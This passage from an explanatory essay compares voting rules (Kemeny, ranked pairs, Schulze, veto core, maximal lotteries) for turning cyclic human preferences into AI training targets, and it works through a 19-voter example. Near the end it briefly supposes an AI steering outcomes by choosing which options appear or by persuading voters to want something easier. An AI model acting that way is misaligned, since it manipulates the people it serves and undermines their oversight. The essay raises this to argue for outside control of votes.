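Their other proposal, which does more for a group, is for the developer to replace multiple labels on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins and so puts a Condorcet winner first. In the 19-voter example, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so A and B tie for first. This method treats a 10–9 majority the same as a 13–6 majority, whereas Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all take the size of the majority into account. Ge and colleagues had already shown that with a linear model, any rule that uses only which side has the majority can contradict a unanimous preference.

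### Training toward the Kemeny ranking

A developer can train a reward model toward the Kemeny ranking by changing the loss. Training usually adjusts scores in small steps that reduce the loss, a method called gradient descent. This doesn't work with Kemeny's count of disagreements, in which each judgment's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the scores contradict it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the jump with a smooth curve. In their "soft Kemeny" loss, a judgment that X is better than Y costs

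1 / (1 + e^((*r*(X) − *r*(Y))/τ))

where τ, the temperature, controls how smooth the curve is. The table compares this cost, for τ = 1, with that of the Bradley–Terry loss.

| *r*(X) − *r*(Y) | Bradley–Terry cost | Soft Kemeny cost |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty for contradicting a judgment grows with the gap between the scores under the Bradley–Terry loss, but never exceeds 1 under the soft Kemeny loss. An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the average soft Kemeny loss approaches the share of judgments that the scores contradict. The best-fitting scores then give the Kemeny ranking or, if the model can't represent it, the best ranking that it can. A model that can represent every ranking therefore has the guarantees of Kemeny's rule, including LIIA, although a summary table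 in the paper lists Kemeny's rule as violating LIIA.

The total in Kemeny's rule is a sum over single judgments, so a program can process it in small batches. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method compare whole chains of majorities, so a program can't split up their calculations in the same way.

Lanctot and colleagues use the same curve in Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method for ranking AI agents and game players. It gives each option X a rating θ(X) between 0 and 100 and minimizes

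Σ *N*(X, Y) / (1 + e^((θ(X) − θ(Y))/τ))

where *N*(X, Y) is the number of voters who prefer X to Y and the sum covers every ordered pair. In the 19-voter example, this total is 57 when all the ratings are equal. It approaches 50 for well-separated ratings in the order ABCD, and 51 for the order BCDA.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest total always give a Condorcet winner the maximum rating. Elo, the chess rating system and a form of the Bradley–Terry model, does not guarantee this. If two voters submit ABC and three submit CAB, then C beats both A and B 3–2, but Elo rates A higher because A wins more comparisons overall.

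Smoothing doesn't make Kemeny's rule easy to compute, however. Gradient descent can settle on ratings that no small change would improve, even though a different order would have a lower total. In the 19-voter example, when τ is small, gradient descent can settle at any of the five rankings that satisfy Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition, not only at ABCD.

### How well the smooth versions work

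An and colleagues tested their loss on artificial preferences over five, seven and nine options, including some that formed cycles. Its rankings were much closer to the Kemeny ranking than those from the Bradley–Terry loss. When they mixed voters with different preferences, their loss always ranked a Condorcet winner first, while the Bradley–Terry loss often did not.

Lanctot and colleagues also used real data from PrefLib. Besides comparing their rankings with Kemeny's, they checked how often gradient descent put an existing Condorcet winner first in 12,680 profiles. The rate was between 92% and 100% for profiles with up to 500 options, depending on the number of options, but only 56% for profiles with more than 500. The theorem about the lowest total therefore gives little practical assurance when there are very many options.

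The method is most useful when many pairs have never been compared. In simulated tournaments with 20 players and four players per game, it came closest to the true ranking whenever at least 59% of the pairs of players had never met. With more complete data and players matched by skill, ranked pairs did about as well.

The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players overall. Ranked pairs could not handle that many players. The researchers built rankings from most of the games and used them to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average. Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong, slightly fewer than Elo and Copeland's rule, which both got 8.34 wrong. A variant with a different loss function got 8.05 wrong, but it does not always put a Condorcet winner first.

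Neither paper trains a language model with its loss, so we don't yet know whether a soft Kemeny reward model would produce a better assistant.

### What the gaps between scores mean

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores can indicate how strongly a group favors one response over another. If 13 of 19 voters prefer X to Y and there are no other responses, the best-fitting gap is log(13/6), or about 0.77. A 10–9 majority gives a gap of only about 0.11.

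Under the soft Kemeny loss, the gap carries no such information. With only two options, a larger gap in the majority's favor always lowers the loss, so a 10–9 majority and a unanimous one both push the ratings as far apart as the limits allow. Without limits, no ratings would be best, because the gap could always grow.

With four options, the gaps between ratings are also misleading. For the 19-voter example, with τ = 1 and limits of 0 and 100, the best ratings are 100 for A, about 66 for B, about 34 for C and 0 for D. The gap between A and B, where the majority is 12–7, is only slightly larger than the gap between B and C, where it is 10–9. The largest gap is between A and D, with A rated 100 points higher although D beats A 13–6. Multiplying τ and the limits by ten would make every gap ten times as large without changing the order. In practice, training would stop long before reaching these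 ratings, so the gaps would also depend on how long it ran.

Lanctot and colleagues use the ratings only to sort the options, so this does not affect their rankings. It would matter in RLHF, where larger differences in score have more effect on a language model's training. With soft Kemeny scores, the temperature and the length of training would partly determine how strongly RLHF pushes the language model toward the top response. A developer who wants to use only the group's ranking could replace the scores with positions in the ranking, but would then have to decide how much each position is worth, which the ranking doesn't determine.

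## Whether a resolved ranking is a defensible target for an AI

Suppose an AI must act on one ranking of A, B, C and D for the 19 voters. Kemeny's rule gives ABCD, ranked pairs gives BCDA, and the Schulze method gives CBDA. One can defend such a ranking as the best estimate of a correct answer, as the fairest compromise among people who want different things, or as the result of a rule the group agreed beforehand to accept. These defenses rely on different premises, and in this example they don't all favor the same rule.

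### The ranking as an estimate

The first defense assumes that a correct ranking exists and that voters disagree because some of them are mistaken. That may be true of 19 engineers who rank four bridge designs by safety, but not of 19 neighbors who want different things from a park. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training on human feedback implicitly makes this assumption, since it treats labelers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared standard.

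Where the assumption holds, ABCD is the most likely ranking if voters err independently. But these 19 ballots best fit voters who order each pair correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At that accuracy, if all 24 rankings were equally probable before the vote, ABCD has an 11% chance of being correct. A has a 30% chance of being the best option, and B has 29%.

The ballots also give us reason to doubt the assumption. With voters this unreliable, we should expect about one ACBD ballot among the 19, but there are six. The chance that any ranking would appear six or more times is below 1%. The six voters probably share values or a source of information, and in either case their ballots are not independent attempts at the same answer.

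If a decision is urgent and easy to reverse, the AI has good reason to choose A once, because it has to do something and no option has a better chance. But this is a poor reason to make ABCD the AI's goal, since a few more judges could easily change the estimate.

### The ranking as a compromise

If the voters want different things, the question is whether a ranking treats them fairly. Whichever of the four options wins in the 19-voter example, a majority prefers another option to it, so that majority's objection can't count against one rule in particular. But it limits how an AI may explain its choice. An AI that carries out A can tell the 13 voters who prefer D to A that Kemeny's rule chose A, but not that the group prefers A to D.

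A more serious complaint is that a bare majority can decide the whole ranking. Suppose ten voters submit ABCD and nine submit DCBA. Every pairwise majority is 10–9 and there is no cycle, so all three rules return ABCD, and nine voters get the exact reverse of the ranking they submitted. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, accept this in elections and in searches for a correct answer, but not where every ranking should have influence in proportion to its weight. Their example is a hotel website whose user wants to sort by 60% price, 30% reviews and 10% location. Kemeny's rule would sort by price alone.

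Their alternative, the Squared Kemeny rule, minimizes the sum of squared distances to the ballots. It is the mean ranking that Young and Levenglick rejected. In the 10–9 example, ABCD is at distance 6 from nine ballots, for a total of 9 × 36 = 324. A ranking at distance 3 from every ballot has a total of 19 × 9 = 171, so the rule splits the six pairs evenly between the two sides. When a profile contains just two different rankings, the rule always divides the disputed pairs as nearly as possible in proportion to the votes. Lederer and colleagues prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies this property together with neutrality, reinforcement and a mild continuity condition. Young and Levenglick's theorem uses the Condorcet condition in place of this proportionality property. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a majority should prevail on every pair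 or share the pairs with the minority.

With more than two rankings, the guarantees are weaker, but simulations show the same tendency. When three-quarters of the rankings came from one cluster and a quarter from another, Kemeny's ranking lay inside the larger cluster and the Squared Kemeny ranking lay between the two clusters.

Sharing out pairs does not help if the AI acts only on the winner. Six rankings tie in the 10–9 example, including ADCB and DABC, so a tie-break can still make either side's last choice the winner. The rule is more useful when the AI will work down the list. Lederer and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee that doesn't know which applicants will accept. However, the rule can rank another option above a Condorcet winner. In the 19-voter example, it agrees with Kemeny's rule on ABCD, which has a squared total of 158, compared with 170 for the Schulze ranking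 and 181 for the ranked pairs ranking.

### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method can override minorities, and they want minorities protected even when the AI needs only one option. Minority opinions did influence the Habermas Machine's statements on average across the experiments, but this doesn't guarantee anything to a particular group.

Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, a concept that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition blocks an option if the percentage of voters in the coalition, plus the percentage of options that all its members prefer to that option, exceeds 100%. The core is the set of options that no coalition can block. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Moulin showed that giving coalitions veto power in proportion to their size always leaves at least one option.

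According to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), the core excludes any option that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last, where *n* is the number of voters and *m* the number of options. Here that limit is 19/4, or 4.75. Five voters rank A last, five rank C last and six rank D last, so the core excludes all three. Only three voters rank B last. The core would also exclude B if ten voters all preferred the same two options to it, but the largest group that does has nine voters, who prefer A and C to B. The core therefore contains only B, the ranked pairs winner.

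This supports B as a compromise, but the result depends on what else is on the ballot. If we add an option E that everyone ranks last, five voters still prefer B, C and D to A, but these are now only three of the five options. The coalition's total is 26% + 60% = 86%, so it can no longer block A, and all four original options are in the core. Adding E would not change the result under Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs or the Schulze method, because E is outside the Smith set.

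Chooi and colleagues deal with this by weighting each statement by how likely a language model is to write it, so that a statement nobody would normally propose hardly counts. But whoever chooses the model and the prompt helps decide which minorities can block what. They acknowledge that voters have to find the distribution broadly acceptable, and suggest either using a model before its final training, which seems more politically moderate, or asking a model to write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters.

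Chooi and colleagues illustrate their objection to the Schulze method with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult, so the Schulze method picks it. Under the veto core, a minority of 49% can block the insult because its share of the voters plus the 99% of statements it prefers exceeds 100%. Chooi and colleagues attribute the problem to clone independence, which makes the 99 neutral statements count as one option. But an insult that beats every neutral statement is a Condorcet winner, so Kemeny's rule would also elect it, even though that rule is not clone independent. The example is therefore an argument against letting majorities decide such matters at all.

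#### How the rules did in simulations

To measure how often this matters, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write one statement for each. The voters then ranked all 100 statements, but the researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They scored each rule's choice by its critical epsilon, which is how far the total of 100% would have to rise before no coalition among all 100 voters could block that choice, so a lower value is better. The table gives averages for the three most polarizing topics.

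| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Borda | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Schulze | 1.08% | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Instant runoff | 2.03% | 2.33% | 0.63% |
| Plurality | 8.65% | 4.60% | 1.58% |
| Random statement | 6.09% | 1.08% | 0.82% |

Veto by consumption always picks from the core of the sample it sees, so its low values are expected. The Schulze method does about ten times worse, but its average is only around 1% on the most divisive topic. Its lack of a guarantee is therefore a stronger objection than its typical results. The rules ranked in the same order on real preference data from PrefLib. The comparison did not include Kemeny's rule or ranked pairs.

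Language models that wrote a new compromise statement also did well with a mixed electorate. On abortion, a model with access to the rankings averaged 0.30%, where lower is better. When all the voters were conservatives, the same method averaged 19.80%, worse than a random statement, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.13%. An AI's judgment of common ground is thus a poor substitute for votes when the group is unlike the general population.

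A veto procedure can also work with very large groups. The procedure draws a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes that voter's least favorite remaining statement until one is left. The number of statements required depends on how strict the guarantee is, not on the number of voters. By the same mathematics, 16 independently drawn statements, the number in the Habermas Machine's first stage, have a 95% chance of including one with a critical epsilon of at most about 17%, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

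### Choosing by lottery

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out that any single choice from a perfectly symmetrical cycle arbitrarily favors one group of voters. A lottery can treat the groups alike. The best-known method uses a maximal lottery, which is one that no other lottery beats on average. To compare two lotteries, we draw an option from each and take the average margin between them. A maximal lottery is also the best way to randomize in a game where two players each secretly name an option and the loser pays the winner the margin, just as it is best to play rock, paper and scissors equally often.

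In the 19-voter example, the maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 7/19 each, D 5/19 and C 0. We can check this by calculating how each option does against the lottery.

| Option | Average margin against the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | (7 × 5 − 5 × 7)/19 = 0 |
| B | (−7 × 5 + 5 × 7)/19 = 0 |
| C | (−7 × 3 − 7 × 1 + 5 × 5)/19 = −3/19 |
| D | (7 × 7 − 7 × 7)/19 = 0 |

No option does better than break even against the lottery, and C, the Schulze winner, does worse, so the lottery gives C no chance of being chosen. A lottery can therefore still take sides among the three rules.

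A maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. It also avoids a conflict that affects every completion rule, in which two groups can elect the same candidate separately but a different one together. When nine voters joined the original 19, Kemeny's rule elected A in each group and D in the pooled electorate. The maximal lottery gives A only a 7/19 chance in the original group, so the two groups don't agree on A. If two groups have the same maximal lottery, it remains maximal when they pool their ballots.

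#### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already samples its responses at random, so a developer can train one to follow a lottery. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a way to do this called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other model, without giving responses scores. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random.

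Researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favorite color, using 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population whose preferences formed a perfect cycle among red, green and blue. When trained with a method from the Nash learning family, the model named each color about a third of the time. With standard RLHF, it named the same color every time. That color was green in the reported run, but only because of chance variation in training.

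A developer can also apply the idea without retraining the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) generates many candidate responses and selects among them using a table of predicted pairwise preferences. With 128 candidates, the method's expected win rate against the response people had preferred was 68%, compared with 47% for a candidate chosen at random.

In practice, Nash learning also penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, which changes the lottery. A parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 for their reported results. With that value and a starting model that gives our four options equal probability, the trained model should choose A about 36% of the time, B 25%, D 23% and C 15%, even though the maximal lottery excludes C.

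#### When more support lowers an option's chances

Maximal lotteries are not monotonic. If one of the BCDA voters had submitted BACD, the maximal lottery would give A a probability of 7/17, or 41%. If that voter then moved A into first place, A's probability would fall to 7/19, or 37%. This is because each option's probability in a three-way cycle depends on the majority between the other two. Moving A above B strengthens the majority for A over B, which raises D's probability and lowers those of A and B.

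Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that Nash learning avoids this for all complete rankings only if τ is at least 1/8. They also looked for violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 profiles in which an average of about 17 people rank four responses. Among profiles where one voter could noticeably change the result, about 5% had a violation when τ was 0.01. In one case, a response's probability fell from 59% to 45% after a voter moved it up.

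The violations disappeared when τ was 0.1. But in the 19-voter example, with the same starting model as before, that setting gives every option a probability between about 20% and 30%. So a penalty strong enough to prevent the violations can leave the votes with little influence.

#### Whether an AI should draw lots

A lottery is also harder to justify to the people it affects. If the draw picks D, the only explanation for the six voters who rank it last is that D had a 26% chance. They also cannot tell from the result whether the AI drew once or kept drawing until it got D. The group can prevent repeated draws by agreeing on a public source of random numbers before it opens the ballots, but that does not make D more acceptable.

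Whether an AI should resolve a majority cycle by a random draw or a fixed rule depends on what it is choosing. A chatbot that answers a question of taste thousands of times can draw its answers at random and give each view its share, although users may be puzzled to get different answers. But if the group is adopting a policy once and can't undo it, a single draw decides the outcome, and most of the group may have to live with an option they dislike. In that case, a fixed rule that the AI can explain step by step seems preferable, even though it treats a symmetrical cycle more arbitrarily than a random draw does.

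### Gambles and menus

Even a perfectly fair ranking can't guide an AI whose actions have uncertain results. Suppose the AI accepts the ranking ABCD and can either carry out B for certain or attempt A, with an even chance of ending up with D instead. If the group values the four options at 10, 9, 1 and 0, B is worth 9 and the attempt is worth 5 on average. If the values are 10, 2, 1 and 0, B is worth only 2 and the attempt is still worth 5. Both sets of values give the same ranking but support opposite decisions. The ranking also contains no information about how much risk the voters would accept.

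A group can handle a few foreseeable risks by putting them on the ballot. If "attempt A" is a fifth option, voters can rank it according to their own values and caution. This is impractical for an AI that meets new gambles every day. Such an AI needs information about strength of preference, which none of the three rules collects.

Adding a fifth option, or removing one of the four, can also change the order of the others. An AI that drafts the options, or rejects some as impractical, could therefore get A, B or C elected by the 19 voters by leaving out one option, even if it doesn't intend to. Halpern and colleagues note that the set of responses a developer compares can reflect sampling and filtering as much as what people want. The group can reduce the AI's power by letting members add options and having someone else review any that the AI rejects.

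### Voting between moral theories

Philosophers have debated a similar choice of rules for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Some theories rank actions without indicating how much better one is than another. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats these theories as voters, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. The book suggests that Kant's ethics, for example, ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, but gives no meaning to the size of the gaps. Such theories provide no values to average, so one has to combine their rankings.

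MacAskill and colleagues call completion rules the gold standard for elections but reject them, including the Schulze method and ranked pairs, for decisions under moral uncertainty. They argue that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the decision worse according to that theory. Every completion rule violates this requirement, for the same reason that every such rule can give voters a worse outcome for voting than for staying home.

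In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a military commander has some confidence in each of five moral theories. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both recommend arming the soldiers heavily. The commander then hears new arguments for one theory and raises its weight from 1/16 to 5/20. Both rules now recommend bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks below arming the soldiers. Borda's rule instead switches from bombing a hospital to arming the soldiers, which the theory ranks higher. MacAskill and colleagues adopt Borda's rule. If the 19 ballots were weights on moral theories, it would choose B.

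Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises two objections to Borda's rule. The rule subtracts the same number of points for every step down a ranking, so it treats theories that only rank actions as if they measured value. Its result also depends on how finely one divides the options. MacAskill had proposed solving the second problem by measuring how large each option is, but Tarsney doubts that a natural measure exists.

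Tarsney recommends the uncovered set instead. When there are no ties, option X covers option Y if X beats Y and every option that Y beats. In the 19-voter example, B covers C because B beats both C and D, and D is the only option that C beats. Nothing covers A, B or D, so the uncovered set consists of those three and again excludes C, the Schulze winner. Tarsney argues that this method mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to completion rules, but it often leaves several options to choose from.

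Another proposal uses chance. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. They favor proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If our 19 voters voted for their first choices, B would have a 7/19 chance, A 6/19, and C and D 3/19 each. Unlike the maximal lottery, this gives C a chance. But it ignores rankings below first place unless the delegates bargain before they vote.

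The argument for Borda's rule is weaker when the voters are people. MacAskill and colleagues set aside strategic voting because their voters are moral theories, which can't misreport their rankings, but people can, and Borda's rule gives them plenty of opportunity. Tarsney's worry about dividing options is also more pressing for an AI that writes the options itself, since it can easily produce several versions of one statement. The argument about changing confidence still applies to an AI whose users come and go, because each new user changes the weights.

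### Agreeing to the rule beforehand

The third defense rests on prior agreement, so the ranking need not be correct or uniquely fair. If the 19 voters agreed to use the Schulze method before they saw the ballots, the AI should choose C, and the ten who prefer B to C can't complain that it ignored them. Under Kemeny's rule, ABCD beats BCDA by only a single disagreement, but that result is as binding as a one-vote win in an election. Of the three defenses, only this one can support any of the rules and still pick out one winner.

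Agreeing on a rule settles the ranking only if the voters agree before seeing the ballots. If they chose a rule afterward, Kemeny's rule, which elects A, would defeat ranked pairs, which elects B, by 12–7, because 12 voters prefer A to B. It would also defeat the Schulze method 11–8. But someone could propose a rule that elects D, such as voting on the options one at a time in the order A, B, C, D. That rule would defeat Kemeny's 13–6, and the choice among rules would repeat the original cycle.

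The voters must also have understood what they accepted. People who agree to "ranked pairs" may not realize that it can elect B when 12 of 19 voters prefer A to B. A developer can show them worked examples, including awkward ones like this, before they agree. Their agreement does not bind anyone who joins later or anyone else the decision affects.

Some theorists apply consent to the outcome as well as the procedure. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats society as consenting to something if nobody with the right to block it does so, and compares several principles for deciding who has that right. By the veto core's standard, the five voters who rank A last have not consented to A, whatever rule they accepted earlier. The group can reconcile the two views by building a veto into the rule from the start. Chooi and colleagues suggest restricting any voting rule to options in the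 core. In the 19-voter example, all three rules would then choose B.

### One decision or a standing goal

All these defenses are stronger when the rule settles a single decision than when its result becomes a lasting goal for the AI. A group that has to pick a meeting place by noon needs a tie-breaker and can choose differently next time. If an AI works toward A for years, that long commitment rests on a difference of one disagreement, and a single voter could have changed the winner by swapping two options.

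Training can magnify small differences further. In RLHF, a response's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability times e^(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* is the strength of the optimization. In the 19-voter example, B's best-fitting score is only about 0.05 higher than A's. Training multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 1.7 when *β* = 10 and by about 190 when *β* = 100. The developer's choice of *β* therefore determines how strongly training favors B, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

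Repeated training on cyclic preferences may not settle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes a process in which each version of a model supplies both the responses and the reference point for the next round. If the preferences form a cycle, the model can keep moving from one response to another. Smaller updates and more responses from outside the current model can restore stability.

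The order of training can matter too. Holliday and colleagues split the voters in CoVal profiles into two groups and calculated the effect of applying Nash learning to one group's rankings and then the other's. With τ at 0.01, at least 18% to 21% of profiles, depending on the starting model, could be split so that reversing the order noticeably changed the result. In one case, reversing the order switched the model from almost certainly giving one response to almost certainly giving another. A developer who adds new users' preferences in stages could unintentionally give the earlier or later users more influence. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, does not have this problem in their analysis.

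An AI can avoid a fixed goal by returning the undecided options to the group. In the 19-voter example, it could return B and C, the two options that Split Cycle leaves undefeated. But the ballots already show that B beats C 10–9, so asking again helps only if people have learned something or want to discuss the choice. Delay can also favor one side. If D is the current policy, it stays in force while the group deliberates, although 13 of the 19 voters prefer B. The group can limit this by setting a deadline in advance, after which the agreed rule decides.

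For long-term tasks, a better goal than "bring about A" is "carry out whatever the agreed rule returns on the current ballots." Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that a static target goes out of date as people's values change, and they suggest methods that keep taking in new preferences. An AI with this goal must still avoid influencing the ballots, because it could also succeed by persuading voters to want something easier. Someone other than the AI should therefore run the votes and decide when to hold them. The AI should also record the margins with the winner, so that it can tell a choice that won by one disagreement from one that nearly everyone supports, and check with the group before doing anything irreversible based on such a narrow win.
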